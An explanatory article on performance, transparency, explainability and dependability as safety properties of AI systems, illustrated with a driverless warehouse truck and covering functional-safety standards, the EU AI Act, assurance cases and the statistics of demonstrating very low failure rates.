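# Performance, transparency, explainability and dependability as safety-relevant properties of AI systems

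## What the four properties mean and how they relate to safety

Engineers use performance, transparency, explainability and dependability to describe any technical system. Performance is how well the system does its task under stated conditions. Transparency is how much people can find out about the system, explainability is whether it can show the reasons behind a result, and dependability is how far people can justifiably trust its service. Safety engineers care about all four because they affect how likely a system is to cause harm and how much anyone can know about that in advance. Most of the vocabulary predates the AI systems engineers now apply it to, and comes from standards for electrical control equipment and research on fault-tolerant computers.

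A driverless truck that carries goods around a warehouse and must stop when a person is in its path can illustrate nearly all of this. Its cameras send images to a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The network estimates the distance to everything in view. Ordinary software then checks whether anything is too close and, if so, sends a stop signal to the motor. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), uses a robot of this kind as a worked example.

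### Safety and risk

IEC 61508, the IEC's basic standard for electrical and electronic safety equipment, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving truck. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so a safe system can still carry some risk. What counts as tolerable depends on what people accept in a given context and on the current state of the art, so an unchanged truck can become unsafe under this definition if either of these changes.

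The stop mechanism is a safety function, meant to bring the truck to a safe state, standstill, when one specific hazardous event threatens. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such protective systems working correctly. The manufacturer can also reduce risk by building a lighter and slower truck, and the warehouse can do so by instructing its staff to keep off the route. The IEC puts inherently safe design first, protective devices second and information for users third. Functional safety belongs with the protective devices.

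These definitions suit machines better than they suit software. ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. The truck fits this definition, and so does a language model that pursues a task over many steps by running programs and editing files, which is what most people now mean by an agent. If that language model deletes a firm's customer records, nobody is injured, and the loss counts as harm only if data are property.

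### Performance under changing conditions

ISO/IEC 22989 defines performance as a "measurable result", which can be quantitative or qualitative. Safety work needs a narrower definition that specifies a task, a set of conditions and a metric. For the truck, performance could be the share of people in its path whom the network detects at distances up to ten metres under the warehouse's normal lighting.

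Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change. A common problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. ISO/IEC's report on functional safety gives two everyday causes, new lighting and a replacement sensor with slightly different electrical behaviour. It also describes a case in which the images stay the same but the right answer changes, because a distance that was safe becomes unsafe when someone raises the machine's speed.

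Many neural networks attach a confidence to each output. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the outputs are correct. For example, if a network that detects people is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the detections it makes with 90% confidence are real people.

### Transparency and explainability

ISO/IEC 22989 distinguishes transparency from explainability, though writers often use "transparency" for both. A system is transparent when appropriate information about its internal processes is available to the people concerned. It is explainable when it can express the important factors behind a result in a way that humans understand.

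Suppose the manufacturer publishes the training images, the network's structure, all its parameters and every test result. The truck is now highly transparent. But when it stops in an apparently empty aisle, nobody can tell why from the parameters, because they do not correspond to steps of human reasoning. A rival manufacturer keeps everything secret but fits its truck with a screen that outlines in red the part of the image that triggered the stop. The shift supervisor can see that the truck stopped because of a dangling strip of packaging film. This second truck is explainable with very little transparency, a combination that ISO/IEC describes as frequent.

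The red outline could also mislead, because an explanation can be clear and coherent but inaccurate. If glare on the floor caused the stop but the outline surrounds the packaging film, the supervisor would remove the film and the truck would halt again the next morning. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output.

Transparency and explainability both have drawbacks. Too much information confuses the people who receive it, and publishing it can conflict with privacy, security and trade secrets. Explainability sometimes reduces performance, since a model that yields explanations of reasonable length may have to contain less information. The right amount of information also depends on the recipient, who may be a developer looking for a defect, a rescue worker after a collision or a bystander.

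Standards bodies have since given each property a separate document. The taxonomy of transparency from ISO/IEC (2025) covers a system's internal processes as well as its intended purposes, its capabilities and limitations, and the uses that its provider rules out. The specification on explainability from ISO/IEC (2025) covers forms of explanation, methods for producing them and ways to evaluate them. Transparency is more useful for safety in the wider sense of giving appropriate information about the system to the people who need it. For example, a warehouse manager gains more from knowing that the truck is not intended for outdoor use than from seeing a diagram of its network.

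### Dependability, and how failures arise

The main concepts of dependability come from computer engineers, who set up a joint committee on terminology in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives two definitions. The original definition is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The trust must be justified, so a truck that was lucky enough to run for a year without failing is not dependable until someone can give grounds for expecting another such year. But every real system sometimes fails, and this definition sets no limit on how much a dependable system can fail. The alternative definition sets one by defining dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

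Both definitions cover five attributes.

| Attribute | Definition | For the warehouse truck |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The truck and its stop function are ready when the shift begins |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | The stop function works on one demand after another, over months |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | Nobody dies or suffers grave injury |
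| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations | Nobody changes the network's parameters without approval |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modifications and repairs | Engineers can replace a camera or retrain the network |

Safety is thus one attribute of dependability. AI standards often classify these properties differently. ISO/IEC 22989, for example, lists reliability and safety side by side, along with robustness, accuracy, security and privacy, as properties for comparing AI systems. The difference is mostly one of classification, but if safety is already part of dependability, it is circular to ask whether dependability makes a system safer, unless the question concerns the other four attributes. The two traditions also differ on how severe a harm must be to count against safety. A broken toe is not a catastrophe, but a warehouse may find a truck that breaks toes intolerable,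 and the IEC's definition covers this case.

Avižienis and colleagues also describe how a fault leads to an error and then to a failure. Suppose the engineers collected no training images of people crouching. That gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months. Then a worker kneels in the aisle to pick up a label. The camera image activates the fault, and the network's output shows free floor where the worker is. This wrong internal state is an error. If the error reaches the motor control, no stop signal comes, and the truck's service departs from correct service, which is a failure.

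An error does not always become a failure. The worker may be kneeling just outside the path, or a laser scanner may trigger the stop independently. A second copy of the same network would not help, because it would have the same gap and miss the same worker. Protection against design faults requires a second channel of different design. A failure in one system is also a fault in the larger system that contains it, so a failure of the network is a fault in the truck, and a failure of the truck is a fault in the warehouse.

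When a trained network makes an error, the fault is hard to identify. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a wrong decision back through the code to the line responsible. A large network often has too many parameters to inspect this way, and one competent engineer might blame the training data while another blames the specification. The 2004 taxonomy's definition of a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error allows for this uncertainty.

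### Why a reliable system can be dangerous

A truck that never moves is safe but useless. Designers face a milder form of this problem whenever they make the stop function more sensitive, which reduces collisions but causes more needless stops. Avižienis and colleagues give availability and safety as an example of conflicting attributes.

The opposite case is worse. Suppose the specification demands a stop signal when a person comes within two metres, but the loaded truck needs three metres to brake. The signal comes every time, as specified, and the truck still hits people. This truck is not reliable in the sense of the 2004 taxonomy, where correct service depends on the function the system should perform, not on the written description of that function. But testers normally work from the written description, so their records will show excellent performance, and the fault in the specification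 may come to light only after a collision.

AI systems are more prone to this problem than conventional ones because data define much of their behaviour and because, as ISO/IEC notes, their development can begin from vague goals. A vague specification makes it hard to define even the tolerable level of safety.

### Properties, metrics and thresholds

"The truck detects people well" is a claim about a property. The share of people within braking distance whom the truck misses is a metric, and a limit on that share, such as one in ten thousand, is an acceptance threshold. (The IEC sets thresholds for protective systems in four grades, called safety integrity levels, each with a maximum rate of dangerous failure.) A good score on the metric is not enough to show that the truck is acceptable. The metric may measure the property badly, for instance if every person in the test images was standing,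 and somebody still has to choose the threshold and defend it.

ISO/IEC's report on functional safety sets out the steps linking these properties to safety. Engineers choose the desirable properties, break each into narrower topics, pick methods and metrics for these, and derive acceptance criteria. They then have to argue that the criteria are consistent with a general principle for accepting risk, such as keeping it as low as reasonably practicable. They can do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

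The same report describes the properties of safety-related systems as ideally "generic and application independent", and adds that engineers select them case by case. The two statements are compatible if the same property can be considered for every system, while the required level and the test depend on the application. For example, failure rate matters for any AI system, but a rather high rate is acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a foot and not for a loaded truck. A language model that summarises contracts needs a different test, since there is no path and no person to detect.

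### Four routes from the properties to safety

The properties can reduce risk in four ways. The system may have fewer dangerous failures, or people may be able to predict the remaining ones, notice and correct a failure before it does harm, or learn from a failure afterwards.

Better performance and reliability improve safety only when they reduce the number of dangerous failures. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test images show a person in a truck's path. One network misses 1 person and triggers 200 needless stops, so it classifies just under 98% of the images correctly. Another misses 10 people and triggers 50 needless stops, so it classifies 99.4% correctly. The second network is more accurate overall but makes ten times as many errors that could injure someone.

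Predicting failures depends largely on transparency and on a record of past failures. A manager who knows that the training data contained no crouching people can forbid floor-level work along the truck's route. Calibration also helps, because the truck can slow down when the network's confidence drops. This works only if the network makes more mistakes when its confidence is low.

To correct a failure in time, people first need some sign of it. If a truck's camera goes dark, the truck can detect the loss, sound an alarm and halt. But a wrong distance estimate looks like any other, so it can lead to what Avižienis and colleagues call an unsignalled failure. An explanation can expose the mistake to a person who is watching. It can also make a wrong output more persuasive and so encourage overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output that one could have rejected. People can also intervene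 when they shouldn't. In an example from ISO/IEC, a driver does not notice black ice, cannot understand why the automated car is driving so cautiously, and takes over the wheel. Taking over adds risk, and an explanation of the car's caution might have prevented the takeover.

Investigators can learn from a failure only if they can reconstruct it. Avižienis and colleagues point out that most design faults left in large, complex software are elusive, meaning they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside demands that engineers struggle to reproduce. Camera images are often transient as well. ISO/IEC therefore makes the use of explanation methods after an incident conditional on the operator having recorded the input data and being able to replay them. If the truck's recorder kept the images, engineers can run those from the seconds before a collision through the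 network again, find that it classifies a kneeling person as floor, and retrain it. Other warehouses with the same truck benefit only if the manufacturer tells them.

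## What safety standards and laws require of AI systems

Before a manufacturer can sell the warehouse truck, it has to persuade an assessor, and often a regulator, that the stop function is good enough. Standards record what engineers, manufacturers and test bodies could agree on about how to do this. They are good evidence of what practitioners think matters for safety, but much weaker evidence that following them prevents injuries, because a committee can publish a standard without testing its effect on injuries. The documents also differ in how binding they are. IEC 61508 contains requirements, ISO/IEC's report on functional safety offers guidance, and the EU's AI Act is law.

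### Does IEC 61508 forbid AI?

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software. Its tables give a recommendation on each technique for each safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Writers often claim that one of these tables recommends against all AI from SIL 2 upwards. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) gives this broad reading and explains it by pointing to properties that AI could undermine, such as predictable behaviour, understandability and a design that engineers can verify and test.

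The entry is narrower than that. Its title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and ISO/IEC lists it among techniques for software architecture, alongside several ways of coping with faults, such as error-detecting codes, retrying a failed operation and dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself. *AI at work* (2021) also reads the entry as being about error correction, and adds that there is no recommendation either way at SIL 1. So the IEC advises against using AI to correct faults in a protective system, which is a different job from that of a camera network that estimates distances.

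Part 7 of the same standard, which describes the techniques, however, calls AI a very efficient way to forecast and correct faults. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, say the standard advises against this use because a control system that corrects itself this way is unpredictable. They argue that AI that performs the control task itself is a separate case because it is a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault.

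"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban. A 1997 draft of the standard (IEC, 1997) allowed developers to use such a technique if they recorded their reasons during safety planning and agreed on them with the assessor. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text by Lundteigen, similarly describes the term as strong advice against a measure that developers can still use if they justify it.

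ISO/IEC notes that a few other standards explicitly forbid AI. The European railway software standard EN 50716 has a table entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in general, and its working group plans an amendment to clarify the scope. According to *Railway Applications*, the amendment would state that the table is mainly about the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

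The narrow reading of IEC 61508 removes one obstacle for the truck's network, but the standard also treats software as deterministic, which is a larger obstacle. Software faults are therefore design faults, and careful development is supposed to remove enough of them. But a trained network gives wrong answers on some share of its inputs however carefully its developers work. Braband and Schäbe propose counting these errors as random failures and allotting the network a share of the system's allowance for dangerous failures. That allowance is so small that 80–99% accuracy, which *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives as the usual aim for AI models, is far too low to meet it.

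ISO/IEC reviewed the tables row by row and found that many of the listed techniques are also hard to apply to a trained model, although most still work for the ordinary software underneath it, such as mathematical libraries. In conventional code, for example, engineers can check that their tests have run every statement and every branch. A deep network typically has no branching statements, so a test with one image can run nearly all of its code, yet engineers learn almost nothing from it about how the network will handle the next image. Requirements are also hard to trace. If the requirement is "detect all pedestrians", someone still has to decide whether that includes a person in a wheelchair.

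One remedy would be to write new tables of AI techniques for each SIL. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a paper from the ExamAI project on auditing AI, considers this option. The new techniques would have to be as effective for AI as the existing ones are for programmed software at the same level, and the project concluded that developers could hardly ever meet this requirement in practice.

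### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's report helps engineers work out where existing standards still apply. It covers AI inside protective systems, conventional protection for AI-controlled machines, and AI tools for developing protective systems. It has no method for AI that makes a machine inherently safer or informs its users.

Engineers first assign a usage level based on what the AI does for the safety function. ISO/IEC puts the truck's distance-estimating network at level A1. The other truck examples in this table are illustrations.

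| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, which can make automated decisions with it | The network that estimates distances for the stop function |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automated decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that generates code for the stop function |
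| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A tool that suggests extra test scenes |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that affects how often the truck meets people |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Stock forecasting on a separate computer |

The technology class depends on how far engineers can show that the AI has the properties they need. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough. A simple linear formula can qualify if an engineer sets its parameters by hand, since colleagues can review it like any other software. In Class II, existing standards cover only part of the problem, but engineers can identify additional methods for the rest. In Class III, engineers cannot identify enough additional methods to cover what the standards leave out. One product can contain components from several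 classes. For example, a network's software libraries may belong to Class I while the trained model running on them belongs to Class II or III.

The level and the class together determine what engineers should do. At levels A1 to C, Class I technology can follow existing standards and Class II technology needs extra requirements. For Class III at these levels, ISO/IEC knew of no suitable set of methods when it published the report in 2024. Level D is acceptable for every class because the isolation protects people whatever the AI does. It is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning after deployment.

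A manufacturer can therefore make its task easier by changing the design. If a conventional laser scanner takes over the stopping and the network only plans routes around people, the network moves from A1 to C. Its mistakes then make the scanner intervene more often but no longer disable the protection.

### The truck example, from properties to criteria

ISO/IEC analyses a simplified truck in which only the protective stop uses machine learning. The other safety functions, such as the emergency stop and the speed limit, are independent of it, and the navigation software is isolated from all the safety functions. Only the network and the depth image it produces therefore need new treatment.

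The analysis divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and human experts (which includes training), and processing inputs to generate outputs. The truck has six desirable properties, each tied to one or more of these stages.

| Property | Questions about the truck | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | What must the network do? Which training images represent the warehouse, and how many are enough? | All three |
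| Domain shift | What if the warehouse differs from the training environment? | Training, output |
| Verifiability | How can engineers assess the network, and how does this relate to existing standards for safety sensors? | Training, output |
| Robustness | How well does the network cope with inputs altered by hardware, surroundings or ageing? | Acquisition, output |
| Interpretability | Are the results understandable, and do they match what the safety requirements lead one to expect? | Training, output |
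| Transparency | Do engineers understand the model's components and the reasons for its design? | Training |

The ISO/IEC report is inconsistent about the last row. Its text lists transparency as the sixth property, but its table has "explainability" in that place. The text is probably right, because the questions are about design choices, which engineers make before and during training, and training is the only stage the table marks. The ability to explain a result would also matter when the truck produces one. The report also uses "interpretability" in two senses. In its other worked example, a car with a camera network, the term is about getting insight into the design, while for the truck it is about understanding the results. An assessor who compares two products by the names of their properties could therefore end up comparing answers to different questions.

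ISO/IEC then works through the steps from property to acceptance criteria for the verifiability of the truck's outputs.

| Topic | What engineers settle | Criteria for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| How to assess the network's performance | What counts as a correct output, and which range of inputs to test | Performance indicators for pixels, images, sequences and the whole data set |
| How performance relates to existing safety standards | Which of the network's metrics correspond to those in the standards | Documents that trace the requirements |
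| How to know that the verification is accurate | Whether to test factors singly or together, what statistics to use, who checks the process and the tools | Test plans, independent review, statistical analysis, qualified tools, an analysis of how the process could fail |
| When verification is complete | How much data to use and of what type, how often to repeat the tests and refresh the data | Test plans, stopping criteria fixed in advance, an analysis of how the process could fail |

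These criteria set out what a manufacturer needs to prepare, but they contain no numbers. For instance, a manufacturer needs pixel-level indicators, but ISO/IEC does not give the value at which the network would fail. ISO/IEC also writes out the analysis for this property only, states that the same analysis applies to the others, and places the network in Class II. In this example, Class II therefore means that engineers can name relevant methods for every property. Whether those methods reduce the risk enough still has to be argued in the assurance case.

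### How an assurance case combines the properties

An assurance case connects the properties in an argument, in which each property supports a particular claim. Averaging scores for the properties makes little sense, because excellent documentation does not make up for a network that fails to detect people.

The main claim for the truck might be that people in its path face no intolerable risk from a failure to stop. The manufacturer supports this with a narrower performance claim, for example that the network misses no more than a stated share of people within braking distance, and backs that claim with a test result. The result applies to the warehouse only if the test images are sufficiently similar to what the cameras record there, as ISO/IEC points out for all statistics of this kind. The performance claim therefore depends on evidence about domain shift.

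Transparency lets the assessor check that evidence. Records of where the images came from can show, for example, that nobody photographed the loading bay at night. Labelling records also matter, because wrong labels are one of the main causes of errors in training. In ISO/IEC's car example, two people label each image independently and a third labels a random 10% of them, which lets the assessor estimate how often labels are wrong.

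Explainability has a smaller part in the argument. A heat map, which marks the features that contributed to a decision, might show that the network reacts to yellow floor markings and not to people, which would defeat the performance claim. But a sensible heat map cannot prove the claim. ISO/IEC warns that an explanation taken from a network's middle layers does not by itself show that the network behaves safely, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate the explanation.

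Requirements for dependability mostly concern the design of the whole truck. ISO/IEC considers it better to make the system tolerate failures than to improve only the AI. For example, a monitor could stop the truck whenever the camera images look unlike the training data, and the manufacturer could then make weaker claims about the network in the safety case. If the monitor is also a trained network, the manufacturer also has to argue that the two networks are unlikely to fail on the same image.

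The whole argument still needs a general principle for accepting risk. One option is to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable. Another, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as comparable existing ones. A manufacturer using GAMAB could take the accident record of trucks with laser scanners as its benchmark.

This structure makes it easier to see what a change would affect. If the warehouse installs new lamps, the evidence about domain shift is out of date and the performance claim that depends on it is in doubt, even though the network hasn't changed.

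### Newer standards for machines and road vehicles

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, on the same subject as the 2024 report. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 on its project page *Artificial intelligence* as a set of requirements on properties, risk factors, methods and architectures, for use with the existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain examples of application. It was a committee draft in spring 2026, and voting and comments closed on 11 April. National bodies can still ask for substantial changes at that stage, so manufacturers cannot yet rely on the text.

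*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which ISO published in December 2024, applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour that arises from systematic errors, random hardware errors, and output insufficiencies, ISO's term for AI output that is not good enough. It describes safety-related properties that developers can use to build an assurance claim that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

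ISO/PAS 8800 has a full chapter on assurance arguments, including the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and another section on metrics, measurements and the design of thresholds. A later chapter provides for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument while vehicles are on the road. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

### General frameworks and the EU AI Act

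Two other documents apply to AI systems of every kind, including those that cannot physically injure anyone. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) is a quality model, a structured list of characteristics for specifying and evaluating an AI system. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair.

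The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes legal duties on the providers of high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI that serves as a safety component in products under some EU product laws. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may trust it too readily, and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. (The Act has separate disclosure duties for general-purpose models.)

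| Document | Performance | Dependability | Transparency | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC's report on functional safety | Suggests types of metric | Discusses reliability and robustness; derives failure targets from those of the whole system | Defines it and refers to ways of judging it | Defines it and refers to ways of judging it |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Includes correctness of results | Includes reliability, with robustness as a part of it | Defines it | Has no separate characteristic for it |
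| NIST framework | Defines validity and accuracy | Defines reliability and robustness | Defines it | Defines it, and distinguishes it from interpretability |
| AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Requires appropriate accuracy; providers must declare levels and metrics | Requires robustness and consistent performance | Requires enough for users to interpret outputs | Requires information that helps explain outputs, where applicable |

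None of the four documents sets a numerical threshold for any of these properties. ISO/IEC 25059 leaves measurement to companion documents. NIST asks organisations to choose their own metrics, record which characteristics they cannot measure, and decide how much risk to tolerate. The AI Act requires providers to publish an accuracy figure but does not define what figure would be "appropriate".

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). There is therefore no record yet of how companies comply with Articles 13 to 15 when the law requires it, or of whether compliance reduces harm.

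### Properties without thresholds

If a standard requires interpretability but gives no measure of it, manufacturers can claim some interpretability for almost any truck. Braband and Schäbe made a similar complaint about the 2019 draft of UL 4600, which requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles. They say it sets out what developers should argue but not how, and they quote its caution that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. They also criticise a proposed measure for AI, modelled on the hazard rate, for lacking a concise definition. The ISO/IEC report has not settled the matter either. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on that report, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how engineers can verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications.

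Defenders of the lists can answer that the right threshold depends on the product and its use, so no committee could set it in advance. The threshold should come from a hazard analysis, in which engineers identify what could go wrong with a particular product and how bad it would be.

ISO/IEC describes how to connect a hazard analysis to the test data. For example, if the analysis identifies a collision with a kneeling worker as a hazard, engineers check that the data include kneeling workers and cover reasonable variations, such as different lighting and clothing. They then check that the examples of each situation are numerous and diverse enough. Finally, they check that the network's output stays the same when an image changes in ways that a person would consider irrelevant.

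The number of combinations to cover grows quickly. Three postures, three levels of lighting, four kinds of clothing and two types of floor give 72 combinations. In practice there are many more factors, and testing every combination is unrealistic. For moderately demanding applications, ISO/IEC suggests pairwise coverage as one standard, in which every pair of values from different factors occurs together somewhere in the data. Twelve well-chosen combinations are enough for this example. But those twelve could include a kneeling worker in dim light and a kneeling worker in dark clothing, yet no kneeling worker in dark clothing in dim light, which may be the case the network misses. For the most demanding applications, engineers may therefore need to cover combinations of three or more factors, depending on how severe the hazard is.

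The answer works well for performance and reliability, where an analyst can start from a tolerable rate of collisions and calculate a tolerable rate of misses. It is harder to apply to explainability and transparency, because no formula converts a collision rate into a required quality of explanation. An analyst could still set a threshold for what people do with the explanation. If a supervisor must decide whether to restart a stopped truck, the analyst could require that a certain share of supervisors correctly identify why it stopped. ISO/IEC's truck example does not include such a requirement.

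Trained networks also make it harder to remedy individual hazards. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design and test a separate measure for each hazard. With a network, the remedy may be to add training data, such as more images of kneeling workers. ISO/IEC points out that nobody can be certain what effect the added data will have, and that it can also change how the network handles other hazards. After every retraining, the manufacturer would have to repeat the tests for all the hazards, including those it thought it had dealt with.

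A hazard analysis also needs a reasonably definite use. ISO/IEC calls for engineers to define the operating domain as precisely as possible, and both of its worked examples are camera networks with one task. A warehouse is also easy to define because it has walls, marked routes and a known set of vehicles. The developer of a language-model agent that edits files for thousands of firms can list some hazards, such as deleting the wrong records, but has no comparable boundary within which to estimate how often they will occur.

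## What statistics and formal proof can show about rare failures

A hazard analysis sets a tolerable rate of dangerous failure for the truck, and the manufacturer then has to show that the truck meets it. If the tolerable rate is one failure in a million hours, nobody will see enough failures during development to estimate the actual rate from them. Engineers can run the system for a long time and, if it doesn't fail, calculate how low a failure rate that result supports. They can also try to prove mathematically that certain failures are impossible.

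For safety functions that operate continuously or more than once a year, IEC 61508 assigns each safety integrity level (SIL) a target band of dangerous failures per hour. The last three columns of this table show how much testing without a dangerous failure would support the upper limit of each band.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one machine | With a thousand machines |
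|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years | 34 years |

### The 3/n rule

Suppose the stop function fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and each hour is independent of the others. The probability of no failure in n hours is then e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is ln 20, or about 3. So after n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Showing at this confidence level that the rate is at most one in a million hours takes about 3 million hours without a failure, and showing that it is at most one in ten million takes about 30 million.

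The same rule works when counting demands instead of hours. If the truck stops correctly for 3,000 people in a row, the upper bound on the probability that it fails to do so for the next person is about one in a thousand.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this length would have had at most a 5% chance of passing without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the truck is good enough. That probability would also depend on what engineers believed before the test.

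A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a manufacturer would then need about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim of one in a million.

Published figures sometimes look inconsistent because each SIL covers a range of failure rates. Braband and Schäbe give 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1, which corresponds to the strict end of its range, and 300 million for SIL 4, which corresponds to the lenient end. This makes the two levels look closer together than they are.

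### When the test record stops applying

The rule assumes that test conditions match those of use, that failures are independent and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for the truck. A thousand trucks can collect 3 million hours in 125 days, but if the test runs from May to September, none of those hours includes a dark winter afternoon. A truck that repeats one route all year meets similar situations thousands of times, so its ten-thousandth hour adds far less information than the formula assumes. Zhao and colleagues accept that events may not be strictly independent or occur at a constant rate, but consider the model an acceptable approximation in many practical cases.

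Updates are a bigger problem for AI systems, because developers often retrain them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests must use the same software version as the reliability claim, and that each version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing. If the truck's manufacturer retrains the network every month and counts only the current version's hours, a thousand trucks collect about 730,000 hours before the count resets. However many years the fleet runs, the best bound these hours can support is about four failures in a million hours, which is within SIL 1.

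Whether the old record still counts as evidence depends on what changed. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One measure it describes divides the difference between these two probabilities by their sum. Suppose the current version has run for 3 million hours without failure. The chance of such a record is 74% if the true rate is one failure in ten million hours, and 5% if it is one in a million. The measure is then 0.87, so the record is strong evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

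Now suppose the hours come from the previous version and retraining could have changed the network in any way. The old record is then equally likely whether the new version is good or bad, so the measure is zero. In practice, retraining rarely changes everything, and the old record is still some evidence about the new version if engineers can show what stayed the same. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on such judgements and prefer grades such as low, medium and high.

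Zhao and colleagues consider the possible defence that a self-driving car's failure rate depends mainly on a conventional safety subsystem that does not change. But they point out that a retrained network makes different mistakes, so the subsystem has to handle different situations. They also reject extrapolating a falling rate of disengagements, which are occasions when a human driver takes over from the car. The trend helps a company plan its testing, but it is not a suitable basis for a safety claim.

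### Why the classic papers called the problem infeasible

Software engineers faced this problem before machine learning became common. A common target in aviation is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a thousand machines would have to run without failure for about 342 years to support a claim that they meet it.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines several ways to avoid such long tests. One is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, but the paper finds that this also needs excessive testing. Another is to have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions failed independently, engineers could multiply their small failure probabilities to get a tiny probability that all three fail together. However, different teams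 can make similar mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and checking by experiment that joint failures are rare enough would take about as long as the test engineers were trying to avoid.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an assessor starts with no useful information about a system and then sees it run for n hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is n/(n + t), which is one half when t equals n. On that record alone, a system that has worked for ten years has only an even chance of working for ten more. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as good development practice, raises the level of dependability that engineers can justify, but not enough to reach the most demanding targets.

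Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation. Drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires nearly a hundred deaths.

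These results show that testing cannot establish very low failure rates before a system goes into service, not that the systems are unsafe. The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the event is. Minor crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so a company can measure their rate with far fewer miles, and driverless fleets have since driven enough to produce their own crash statistics.

### Adding prior evidence to the test record

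Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, for example from verifying part of its design, running simulations or building similar systems. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test record, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the distribution they choose. A convenient guess can therefore make a dangerous system look safe.

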